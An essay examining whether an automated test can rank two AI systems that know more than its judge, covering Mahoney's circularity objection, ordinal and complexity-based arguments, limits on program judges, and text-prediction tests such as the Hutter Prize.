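# Can an automated test tell which of two systems is more intelligent if the judge knows less than they do?

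## The objection that a judge must know more than the systems it compares

An automated intelligence test is a program that puts questions to a system, compares the answers with a list of correct ones and reports a score. Researchers use such tests, called benchmarks, to rank artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The method works as long as somebody knows the correct answers. Suppose an engineer asks two systems whether a new alloy will crack at minus 60 degrees Celsius. One says it will and the other says it won't. One system has done better than the other, but the engineer can't tell which because she doesn't know the answer herself. A program she wrote to mark the answers couldn't tell either, because she would have nothing to put in its answer key.

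The judge's ignorance of metallurgy matters only on questions where the systems disagree, since the other questions do not separate them. If she can't tell which answer is right, she can't use the question to compare them. And if both systems know far more metallurgy than she does, they will both get the easy questions right, and most of the questions they disagree about will be too hard for her to judge.

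The judge in a test is whoever or whatever decides which answers count as right. Here the engineer is the judge, but a judge can also be a program or an event. If she cools a bar of the alloy and watches it, what happens to the bar determines which answer is right. Hernández-Orallo (2020) describes two set-ups for evaluating AI beyond the human level in which a machine takes over from the human judge and gets better at assessing as the evaluation goes on. Ground truth is the set of answers against which a test scores its subjects. A test is automated if a program does all the scoring, even if people supplied the ground truth.

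The circularity objection is that testing for greater intelligence requires a judge that already has it. This is the main reason to think that an automated test can't rank two systems that both know more than the people who built the test.

### Where the objection comes from

Matt Mahoney (2008), a computer scientist who works on data compression, stated the objection in one line of a list in *Is there a model for RSI?* He posted it on 15 June 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which a system makes a better version of itself, that version makes a better one still, and so on. Mahoney asked whether anyone had a model of this process, even a toy simulation with agents much less intelligent than people. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and a fitness function set from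 outside selects the survivors. He also ruled out agents that receive outside information on how to improve.

His post lists arguments on both sides. In favour of RSI, computing power was growing, and evolution had needed only about 10^7 bits of genetic information to build brains that can learn 10^9 bits, so people are not obviously too limited to understand their own design. Against it, an agent that could reliably "produce or test" a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. The next line adds that nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200. (Another item, on algorithmic complexity, is a separate argument about what one program can output.)

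So Mahoney was asking how a parent could steer its own improvement if it cannot tell whether its child is any smarter. Denis (2008), another member of the list, quotes in a reply a message of 16 September 2008 in which Mahoney set conditions for recursive self-improvement (RSI). The agents must know the goal, how to compute it and how to test themselves or their offspring for progress, and they may use only information that was there at the start. By that standard, human education, evolution and economic growth do not count as RSI.

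Someone who only wants to rank two systems is under no such ban. Their test may draw on other people, experiments, or anything else that happens in the world. The objection therefore has to hold without the condition it mainly relied on, and Mahoney's later messages give some idea of how well it does.

In the June thread, Stuart Armstrong claimed that approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level already existed. The thread's suggestions included winning an election and producing a blockbuster film. Mahoney answered on 20 June 2008 that voters and film-goers are the judges in those cases, and that a large group of people is collectively more intelligent than any individual. On this view the judge must still be smarter, and the limit only rises from one person to all of humanity. But this assumes what it needs to prove. Most people who buy a ticket could not have made the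 film, alone or together. They don't need to be able to, because a blockbuster is by definition a film that a great many people buy tickets for, so their purchases determine whether a film is one without anyone having to know the answer beforehand.

By September, on a different mailing list, Mahoney (2008) was allowing for judges that are not people. He was replying to a proposal to measure a system by its output relative to the resources it uses. As he pointed out, a program that prints "paperclip" forever would score very well by that measure, so somebody has to judge which output is useful, and people cannot do this above their own level of intelligence. That leaves outside tests by systems more complex than a single human brain. He knew of two: the economy, where the score is dollars, and evolution, where it is descendants. Neither requires anybody to know the right answers in advance.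 It is less clear that they measure intelligence, since some people inherit their money and bacteria leave more descendants than people do.

Mahoney (2009) made the bluntest version of the objection in October 2009, in reply to a list member called Luke, whose to-do list for building a safe AI included developing automated tests of whether a system is intelligent. Mahoney argued that such a test works only if the tester is more intelligent than the system, because otherwise the tester couldn't tell whether the system's answers were right. Luke offered two counterexamples. The first was code-breaking, where a tester can set a puzzle and check the solution with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to solve it. In the second, the system is given a laboratory full of ordinary ingredients and told to make a drug that will cause the tester to hallucinate, and it is graded one hour after it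 delivers the drug.

Mahoney answered only the first. A system might reply that it cannot break the code because no faster method exists, and the tester would not know whether this was true. This is a fair objection to measuring how good a single system is, but it is weaker when comparing two, because a system that produces the key has beaten one that says the code can't be broken.

The objection has since become a practical worry, as AI systems have reached the top of one benchmark after another. *Measuring ASI*, a February 2026 essay, applies it to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far smarter than any human. The essay argues that tests stop where human knowledge stops, because people test models on questions whose answers they already know. It proposes having the AI write an exam that people cannot pass but whose answers they can verify. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and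 colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a test of superintelligence that does not use human-centred questions or expected answers.

### The premises

Mahoney never set the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it needs four premises.

1. A test can rank two systems only by giving each of them a score.
2. It can give scores only by comparing the systems' answers with right answers.
3. The right answers must come from a judge who knows them.
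4. A judge can know them only if it is at least as intelligent as the better of the two systems.

If all four premises hold, no test can rank two systems unless its judge is at least as intelligent as the better one. To extend this to automated tests, the objector must add that a program knows nothing its builder did not know. Taken literally, that is false, since chess programs find moves their programmers never would. But a builder who uses a strong program as the judge needs some reason to trust its verdicts, and the objector will ask how she got that reason. So whether the objection applies to automated tests depends mostly on the four premises.

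Premise 4 looks the weakest. A clerk with an answer key can mark a mathematics olympiad. The objector will say that somebody cleverer wrote the key, which is often true, but the objector then concedes that the person who applies the ground truth can have very different abilities from the person who discovered it. A milder thought behind premise 4 is harder to dismiss. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Above-Average AI Scientists* that it is "hard to distinguish the grades above your own", and asks whether the best physicist of ancient Greece could have visualised Newton. The physicist probably could not have, but Yudkowsky's point is about one person judging another, and a Greek who couldn't understand Newton's mathematics could still have noticed whose eclipse predictions came true.

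Premise 4 is ambiguous because the word "know" covers four abilities. The puzzle of finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 can illustrate them.

- A judge can produce the answer if it can work it out unaided, here by a few minutes of trial division.
- A judge can hold the answer without ever having worked it out. Whoever made the puzzle by multiplying 89 by 97 holds it.
- A judge can recognise the answer when shown it. Given 89 and 97, anyone who can multiply will see that they are right.
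- A judge can find an error in a wrong answer. If someone offers 84 and 103, the product must be even because 84 is even, and 8,633 is odd.

With primes of several hundred digits, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer produce the answer in a reasonable time, but holding the answer, recognising it and finding errors in a wrong one still take little computation. Premise 4 is plausible for producing an answer but false for the other three abilities, at least for puzzles like this one. Mahoney's phrase "produce or test" groups producing with the other three.

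A model can write a question without having a correct answer to it, and still find the error in the answer it gives. *Measuring ASI* reproduces an attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write the sort of exam that the essay calls for. One question listed ten six-letter words, beginning with ANCHOR, that the model claimed to have chosen by a hidden rule. When it revealed the rule, which was that the consonants of each word run in alphabetical order, it tested the rule on ANCHOR and found that it failed, because N comes before C.

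None of this helps the engineer with the alloy. She doesn't have the answer, and she can't tell whether "it will crack" is true by reading it. She might find a mistake in one system's reasoning, but a bad argument that the alloy will crack does not show that it won't. For some questions, the judge has none of the four abilities and has to wait for the event or drop the question.

For problems whose answers are easy to check, Mahoney objected instead to how the problems are chosen. In the June 2008 thread he argued that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them, because people only believe a problem is hard when many have tried it and failed. Yet he also described two agents that compete on easily checked puzzles which may or may not be hard, and he granted that the winner is arguably a little more intelligent than the loser on average. He objected that this contest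 detects intelligence too weakly. In his model, the agents are a parent and a modified copy that is on average worse, and he thought the contest would not pick out the rare better copies well enough to make up for that. This is a serious problem for self-improvement, but someone comparing two fixed systems can make the test more sensitive by asking more questions.

Methods of testing without a superior judge differ in which premise they reject. Formal measures and tests of text prediction reject premise 3. Formal measures add up the rewards that a system would earn across all computable environments, and the environment supplies the reward, so no judge has to know the best action. In text prediction, the right answer is whatever a person wrote next. Three other methods reject premise 4. Problems with planted answers are built from the solution outwards, so the test-maker holds an answer that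 she could not have worked out from the problem alone. Problems that are easy to check let a judge recognize a correct answer that she could not produce. Schemes for weaker judges, who could not produce the answers they rule on, rely on the judge to find errors, often with help from a rival system. Contests between systems reject premise 2, since a chess referee, for example, needs to know the rules but not the best moves.

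### Ranking without measuring

Premise 1 is false as it stands. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that whatever can be measured can also be compared, but not everything that can be compared can be measured, because there may be no natural unit or the relation may leave some pairs unranked. Comparison is therefore more basic than measurement. For example, geologists ranked minerals by hardness by seeing which ones scratched others, which gave an order but no numbers. Similarly, a system that solves every problem another system solves, and some more, ranks above it on those problems, whatever their scores.

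This makes Mahoney's line about IQs above 200 much less persuasive. A modern IQ score measures a person's rank among other people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow the bell curve even at the extremes, about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher, and far fewer people than that are alive. Testers cannot assign such scores because they have nobody to calibrate them on. This limits measurement against a human population, but a test might still show that one of two very capable systems beats the other.

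Wang's other point is that "more intelligent than" may be only a partial order, in which case some pairs of systems can't be ranked, however good the judge. One system might be better at proving theorems and worse at planning a journey. Wang, who has spent years on a reasoning system called NARS, thinks even different versions of NARS are only partially ordered, since results may depend on the environment and the task. He thinks systems whose designers meant different things by "intelligence" can't be compared in intelligence at all, though one can still compare their skill at a particular job.

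Wang also separates two quantities that a single test score mixes up. S(t) is a system's problem-solving ability at time t, and S′(t) is the rate at which that ability grows with experience. An ordinary benchmark measures S(t), which Wang calls skill. He thinks S′(t), the capacity to learn, is closer to what people mean by intelligence. A program with a fixed set of excellent routines has a high S and an S′ of zero, so it could beat a quick learner today and lose to it next year. Even a tester who had every right answer would still have to decide whether to rank systems by skill or by capacity to learn.

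*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against the same assumption, which it calls the linear model, that all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. If AI does not fit that scale, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious, and such a failure does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent result on an IQ test does not prove broad ability either.

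*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) counts system A as at least as intelligent as system B if A can imitate B so well that B cannot tell the imitation from another copy of itself. Some pairs of systems may not be comparable on this definition, although Mitropolsky takes any two to be. If A cannot pass for B and B cannot pass for A, the definition ranks neither above the other, which is the situation Wang describes.

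Wang proposes a percentile in place of a measurement. A system has an "IQ" of p if it is more intelligent than p per cent of the systems that testers have compared it with, and the score holds as long as that comparison group stays the same. He treats each test as one piece of evidence and expects no single test to settle the matter, because every choice of problems introduces a bias. A more ambitious alternative is to score each system on every possible task. This ranks every pair of systems, but the ranking depends on how much weight each task gets.

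## What proofs about idealised agents show

Mahoney's 2008 post gave no proof that an agent must be as intelligent as whatever it produces or tests. Some mathematical results seem able to supply one, but they concern ideal agents with unlimited time, so it isn't obvious what they imply for a tester with a budget and a deadline.

### Ranking agents by the ordinals they know

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander (2019) proposes using an ordinal to score the intelligence of an agent that does nothing but know things. The agent sits in an empty room and spends eternity listing every fact it knows. It knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, never knows anything false, and is mechanical, meaning that a computer program could produce the same list.

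Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the smallest ordinal greater than every finite number, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2. There is no largest ordinal, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. Someone who counts down from ω has to pick a finite number next, say a million, and will then reach zero within a million steps.

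An agent can name an ordinal by giving a program that stands for it, called a notation. A program that halts without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only a notation for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs stand for. The computable ordinals are those with notations.

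An agent's score is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation and knows that it is a notation. Alexander also describes this as the supremum, or least upper bound, of those ordinals. An agent that recognised only the notations for finite numbers would score ω. Alexander calls the score a measure of intelligence because naming much larger ordinals takes creativity. The agent has to spot the pattern in the notations it already has and invent a way past it. No mechanical agent can recognise every notation. A program that printed every notation and nothing else would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself and stand for an ordinal greater than the one it stands for, which is impossible.

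According to Alexander's main theorem, an agent A must score higher than an agent B if two conditions hold. The first is that A "totally endorses" B, which means that A knows B is truthful and knows B's code. B is truthful if whatever it knows is true. A knows B's code in the sense that, for any property A can state, A has a program that lists exactly the things B knows to have that property. The second condition is that both agents know the rule that a program is a notation whenever all its outputs are notations.

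1. Since A knows B's code, A has a program P that prints exactly the programs B knows to be notations.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
3. By the rule, A knows that P is a notation too.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal B can name, and that is B's score.
5. A's score is greater than every ordinal A can name, including the one P stands for, so it is greater than B's.

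For example, if B recognised only the notations for finite numbers, P would stand for ω, and A would score at least ω + 1. A never has to run P, so it doesn't matter how slow B is to simulate.

It follows that no agent can totally endorse itself, which the logician William Reinhardt had already shown, and that any chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next must end. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), Alexander applies this to artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that build other AGIs. The Knight-Darwin law is the biological principle that no line of organisms fertilises itself forever. An AGI that builds another without help presumably knows the child's code. If it also knows that the child is truthful, the child scores lower than the parent, so a line of AGIs each built this way must end. Choosing the child's design at random doesn't avoid this limit, since the parent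 would have to trust every design it might pick. Two parents can avoid it if each writes part of the child's code and keeps that part secret from the other. But if a single ancestor built both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would score lower than that ancestor.

This result may show little about intelligence. Alexander grants that the child might be faster than its parent and better at solving problems, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the score. An engineer who used the score to judge which system is better at metallurgy could get the wrong answer.

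The result also depends on A knowing a great deal about B. Logicians have a parallel result about theories instead of agents. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) considered theories that extend a standard base theory of arithmetic and are sound, meaning that everything they prove within a certain broad class of statements is true. They proved that there is no endless chain of these theories in which each proves the next one sound. But there are endless chains of sound theories in which each proves only that the next is consistent (free of contradictions). *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) likewise describes endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

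Comparing test scores requires even less. A judge who asks two systems for the prime factors of 8,633 only has to multiply the numbers they send back. She needn't have seen either system's code, and she can assume both lie whenever it suits them. Alexander's theorem shows that an agent which totally endorses another ranks above it. The objection depends on a different claim, that an agent able to rank two others must rank at least as high as the better one. The theorem doesn't support that claim and suggests a counterexample: a judge who learns from somebody else that A totally endorses B can conclude that A ranks higher, even if she knows very few ordinals.

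Something like the objection does hold for one kind of question: whether a given program is a notation for an ordinal. Suppose a judging program never accepts a false notation. Then a program that prints everything the judge accepts is itself a notation, for an ordinal greater than any the judge accepts. So every such judge has an upper limit, and if two agents both name ordinals above it, the judge can't confirm either answer. But notations are unusually hard to check, because checking one means working out what a program will print over an unlimited run, what the programs it prints will print in turn, and so on. Few questions that anyone would put in a test are this hard to check.

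### The argument from complexity

The other argument starts from the length of programs. The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on some fixed general-purpose computer. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string with the short description "32 repetitions of '01'". A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another computer or programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), this constant may be large for LISP and Python, but it stops mattering for long enough strings.

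A program that runs without outside input can add almost nothing to its own complexity. If a program p prints a program q, then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

because one way to describe q is to describe p and add "run this and keep what it prints". The constant c is the length of the added instruction, and it is the same for every p and q. If p had a complexity of a million bits and c were a thousand, the complexity of q could not exceed 1,001,000 bits.

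*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a Twitter user, Anton, who used this bound to argue that no program can improve itself by writing a more intelligent one. Anton defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the information available, and assumed that a program which predicts better must be more complex. An objector could similarly argue that a short test program can't hold enough information to judge systems far more complex than itself.

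The bound is correct, but it concerns complexity rather than ability. As noted in the reply to Anton, an ideal reasoner can have quite a short specification, while a flawed one can have almost any complexity, because a full description has to include exactly how it goes wrong in each case. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Complexity and Intelligence*, where he observes that swallowing a bucket of random bits would raise your complexity without making you better at mathematics. He also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which a vast civilisation eventually evolves. The civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits, since those bits are enough to produce it. The programmer is far more complex, because singling out one particular brain takes many more bits. Yet nobody would expect the programmer to beat the civilisation at anything difficult.

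In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves a theorem close to the one Anton needs. It concerns predictors, which are programs that guess the next bit of a sequence. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. To prove this, he builds a sequence by running the predictor and always writing down the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, even though the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

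Legg's theorem concerns predictors guaranteed to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but simple predictors can do very well on particular complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. Legg also describes a single predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2^n steps (for all large enough n), so the sequences that require a complex predictor are ones nobody could compute in practice. He also proves that no one can show from a given set of axioms that a particular predictor has the guarantee once the complexity it covers exceeds a limit, which he puts at roughly 1,000. A tester therefore can't certify that a very powerful predictor has the guarantee, but she can still see which of two predictors makes fewer mistakes on the sequences she tests.

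Algorithmic complexity also ignores running time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that bounds of this kind mislead because they assume an observer with unlimited computation. Their main example is AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and a learning algorithm, without any human games. By the bound, the trained system is hardly more complex than the short program that trained it. But anyone who has only the short program must spend thousands of hours of processor time before it plays well. They also prove a result about pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch k random bits into n bits that no fast program can tell from random ones. To an observer with limited time, the output holds nearly n − k more bits of information than the input, although the generator is short and adds no randomness of its own.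 (Tests built from short programs make use of this gap between how easy data is to produce and how hard it is to predict.)

The bound also doesn't apply to a system that takes in data from outside. A program that lacks the information to work out whether an alloy will crack at minus 60 degrees can't get it by rewriting itself, but it can by observing a bar of the alloy. Yudkowsky thinks outside data helps much less with mathematics, since a closed system with enough memory could simulate every observation it might make and its own reaction to each. A test-maker can give a short program an answer key or connect it to a laboratory, and the program still only has to print which system did better.

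### Why every automated judge makes some mistakes

A change to a system is an improvement only relative to some criterion, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) notes when it applies limits on information growth to language models. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a program can apply such a criterion without error. Their result bears more directly on automated tests than Alexander's theorem or the complexity bound, because it concerns a program that must decide which of two others is better.

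In the proof, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The judge is a program that compares an old program with a new one, always reaches a verdict, and should accept the new one exactly when it scores higher. Suppose the old program outputs 0, and so scores 0. The new program runs the judge on the old program and itself, then outputs 0 if the judge accepts it and 1 if the judge rejects it. A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The judge is wrong either way, because the new program scores 0 if accepted, the same as the old one, and 1 if rejected.

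Giving the judge access to random numbers or hiding its code doesn't remove the problem, although hiding the code makes the troublesome program harder to find. Moser and colleagues say this part of their work is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can decide about other programs.

The theorem supports a different conclusion from the circularity objection, although it may look like the same argument in mathematical form. The program that defeats the judge doesn't have to be intelligent, because it only needs to run the judge and output the opposite of what the verdict implies. A more intelligent judge would fail in the same way on a program written for it, so the failure doesn't depend on the judge being less intelligent than the systems it compares. The theorem also doesn't cover judges that consult a person, because they are no longer just programs.

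The difficulty goes away once the test has a time limit. If the test has a finite number of questions and a program must answer each within T steps, the judge can always run both programs for T steps per question and compute which scored higher. The program that defeated the judge now scores 0, because it would have to run the whole judging procedure inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

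The comparison then covers only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every change raises the timed score and lowers the true one. In one case, the original program can solve all ten tasks but always answers slightly too late, so it scores 0. Each change makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After five changes, its timed score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks. A judge that re-ran the test with a slightly longer limit would detect the loss.

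## Scoring two systems on predicting what a human wrote next

The engineer can't tell whether her alloy will crack, but she can find out which of her two systems better predicts what metallurgists write. She takes a metallurgist's report that neither system has seen, and a program feeds it to both one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, both systems give a probability to every symbol that could come next. The program then reveals the symbol the author wrote and records the probability each system gave it.

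The program scores each predictor by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 0 gives an infinite loss. The program adds up the losses over the whole text and ranks the predictor with the smaller total higher, which requires no knowledge of metallurgy or English.

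The correct prediction is whatever symbol the human wrote next, so the right answers don't have to come from a judge who knows them. The writer needn't be more intelligent than the systems, and nobody has to check whether the text is true.

### A worked example on four bits

Suppose the text is only four bits long and the bits turn out to be 1, 0, 1 and 1.

| Bit that occurred | Probability from A | A's log loss | Probability from B | B's log loss |
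|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.7 | 0.515 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.7 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.7 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.7 | 0.515 |
| Total | | 1.36 | | 2.06 |

A wins by 0.70 bits, although B did better on the third bit. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the totals also give the probability each system assigned to the whole sequence, which was 0.39 for A and 0.24 for B. Counting only correct guesses would have produced a tie, because both systems gave every bit that occurred a probability above one half.

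Four bits are far too few to compare the systems reliably. If A had given the actual fifth bit a probability of 0.1 and B had given it 0.3, A's total would have risen to 4.68 bits and B's to only 3.80. A real test needs a long text, so that a few lucky or unlucky predictions don't decide the result.

Log loss also penalises overconfidence. If a person writes 1 in 70 per cent of cases like this one, a predictor that assigns 1 a probability of 0.7 loses 0.88 bits on average, and a predictor that assigns it 0.9 loses 1.10.

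A test that scores predictions of bits can use any text, because computers store text as bits. The probability of a character is the probability of its first bit, times the probability of its second bit given the first, and so on. For example, suppose an alphabet has four letters, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a predictor gives 0.6 to a first bit of 0, and then 0.5 to a second bit of 1, it has given the letter 01 a probability of 0.3. Its log losses (base 2) on the two bits are 0.74 and 1.00, which add up to 1.74, the same as the loss on a single symbol with probability 0.3. So scoring predictions one bit at a time gives the same total as scoring predictions of whole letters or words.

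Language models predict tokens, chunks of text whose length varies from model to model, so loss per token would favour models with short tokens. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore divide the total loss by the number of characters in the text, which gives bits per character.

### How log loss becomes file size

Many versions of this test measure the size of a compressed file instead of asking for probabilities. The two measures agree because of a method called arithmetic coding. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) describes it as giving every possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, with a width equal to the text's probability. The encoder stores the shortest binary number in that interval. Wide intervals contain short numbers, so probable texts make small files.

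The encoder finds the right stretch by narrowing the line one symbol at a time. Here it encodes the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 using predictor A, and always assigns the lower part of the current stretch to 0.

1. A gives 1 a probability of 0.9, so the encoder keeps the upper nine-tenths of the line, from 0.1 to 1.
2. A gives 0 a probability of 0.8, so it keeps the lower 80 per cent of that stretch, from 0.1 to 0.82.
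3. A gives 1 a probability of 0.6, so it keeps the upper 60 per cent, from 0.388 to 0.82.
4. A gives 1 a probability of 0.9, so it keeps the upper 90 per cent, from 0.4312 to 0.82.

The last stretch is 0.3888 wide, the probability A gave to the whole sequence. It contains one half, or 0.1 in binary, so the encoder only has to store the digit 1. With predictor B, the same steps end in the stretch from 0.5499 to 0.79. The shortest binary number in that stretch is 0.11, or three-quarters, so the encoder has to store two digits.

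To recover the text, a decoder runs the same predictor and retraces the steps. With A, one half lies above 0.1, so the first bit must be 1. The decoder gives that bit to the predictor and continues until it has four bits. The stored number is always less than one bit longer than the total log loss. That difference is negligible for a text of a million characters, so the better predictor makes the smaller file.

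Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good language models are equivalent to good compressors of a restricted kind, called monotone. It also proves that the restriction is necessary exactly when a certain kind of one-way function exists. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. The engineer can ignore this if her systems output probabilities directly.

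### What the writer wrote, or what judges expected

People can supply the ground truth for this test in two ways. The program can score the systems on the text a person wrote, or on the symbol a panel of human judges says it expects next after reading the text so far. The two methods can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

Suppose a metallurgist cooled a bar of the alloy, saw it crack, and wrote "cracked". System A had given "cracked" a probability of 0.9 and "held" 0.1, while System B had given them 0.4 and 0.6. If we score the systems on the metallurgist's word, A loses 0.15 bits and B loses 1.32. If we score them instead on the word of a panel that knows no more metallurgy than the engineer and expects "held", A loses 3.32 bits and B loses 0.74, and B wins because it shares the panel's mistake.

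The circularity objection therefore still partly applies to a panel. Systems get credit for knowing what the judges believe, and other knowledge helps only if it improves their predictions of the judges. A written text, by contrast, can contain knowledge that no reader has, because its author may have run an experiment or spent a year on a proof before writing the next line.

Texts also contain mistakes. If the metallurgist misread a gauge, a system that predicts the wrong figure scores higher than one that predicts the right figure. But the text also contains the author's discoveries, which a panel with no access to the laboratory could only guess at. The panel's one advantage is that its majority choice would vary less, if the panel is large, than a single writer's nearly random choice between words like "cracked" and "fractured". The compression tests that Mahoney and others have built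 use written text.

### Prediction and the imitation game

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Mahoney argued that predicting text perfectly is at least as hard as passing the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Mahoney thought it was a poor way to compare systems because the result depends on which people take part and nobody can repeat it exactly. His argument that prediction could replace the game has four steps.

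1. Human conversation follows some probability distribution P, which gives every possible exchange of messages its probability. Nobody can write P down, but people conform to it whenever they talk, since P just describes what they do.
2. An ideal predictor gives every text the probability P gives it. No other predictor can have a lower average log loss on human text.
3. If the judge asks a question q, the machine can use P to work out how likely a person is to give the answer a. The formula is P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q), where qa is the question followed by the answer.
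4. A machine that picks its answers at random with these probabilities answers just as a person would, so the judge can only guess.

As Mahoney acknowledged in 2006, this makes two assumptions. The judge and the human contestant must have the same probability distribution over answers to any question. The judge must also use that distribution to recognise answers as well as to produce them, so that an answer the judge would be unlikely to give also looks unlikely to the judge. Real people don't satisfy either assumption, but Mahoney replies that dropping them only helps the machine. A judge who expects people to differ will attribute some of the machine's odd answers to normal variation, and a judge who overlooks an odd answer can't count it as evidence against the machine.

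An ideal predictor would pass the Turing test, but a machine with a bad model of people can also pass, so Mahoney calls prediction the stricter test. In Mahoney's calculation, the judge measures how surprising each contestant's answers are by their log loss under the judge's own expectations. On average, the machine passes if its answers surprise the judge no more than the person's do.

Suppose the judge asks what colour roses are, and 70 per cent of people say red, 20 per cent pink and 10 per cent white. If the judge expects exactly this, a person's answer surprises the judge by 1.16 bits on average. A machine that always says "red" surprises the judge by only 0.51 bits, so it scores as more human than a person does. If the same machine had to predict what people write, and put all its probability on "red", its loss would become infinite the first time somebody wrote "pink".

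Mahoney's calculation assumes that the judge knows nothing about how machines answer. A real judge might notice that one contestant always gives the most common answer and become suspicious. The claim that prediction is the stricter test depends on this doubtful assumption, but the assumption isn't needed to claim that an ideal predictor could pass the imitation game.

The engineer's main problem is that neither of her two predictors is ideal. The argument doesn't prove that the one with the lower loss is more intelligent, since it might only be better at predicting punctuation.

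Mahoney had reason to think that more than punctuation was involved. Someone completing "roses are r_" can use the facts that a vowel usually follows an r at the start of a word, that an adjective is likely after "are", that roses have colours, and that they are often red. A predictor that uses all four facts will do better than one that uses only the first. He tested this by running seven compression programs on a novel by Thomas Hardy. He then damaged the text in three ways, swapping pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. Since anyone could reverse the swaps, the damaged text held the same information as the original. Mahoney found that the programs that compressed best made more use of grammar and meaning than the others. This is modest evidence, because none of the seven programs could have answered a question about the plot.

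### The Hutter Prize

Jim Bowery's *The C-Prize* (June 2005) proposed a contest that would rank AI systems by compression. Each entrant would write a program that takes no input and prints a large collection of human writing, and the smallest program would win. Bowery argued that anyone who can predict what a person will say has modelled that person's mental processes, and so has all of that person's mental faculties and perhaps more. This claim is too strong for imperfect prediction, because a friend could guess half of a surgeon's sentences without having half of the surgeon's skill.

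Mahoney joined the discussion and said he had asked the US National Science Foundation the year before to fund almost the same contest, with a $50,000 prize, and it had refused. Bowery suggested Wikipedia as the text. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter then paid for the prize, which opened in 2006 and is now named after him.

According to the Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, entrants have to compress enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, so that a decompressor can restore every byte. The score is the combined size of the compressed file and the decompressor. The program must run in under 50 hours with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, and it may not receive outside information. An entry must beat the record, now about 110 megabytes, by at least 1 per cent, and earns roughly 5,000 euros for each per cent of improvement.

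Mahoney explains that the decompressor counts towards the score because an entrant could otherwise put a complete copy of Wikipedia inside it and submit an empty compressed file. Counting both parts makes the score an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the extract. The organisers could have prevented the same trick by using a secret text, but Mahoney wanted anyone to be able to check the results. He also preferred exact restoration because, if programs could restore the ideas in different words, people would have to judge how good each restoration was.

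Even a judge who knows very little can run this test. She starts the program, checks that its output matches the original file, and notes the program's size. In the same 2008 thread where he raised the circularity objection, Mahoney listed finding a smaller program that outputs a Wikipedia snapshot among the problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

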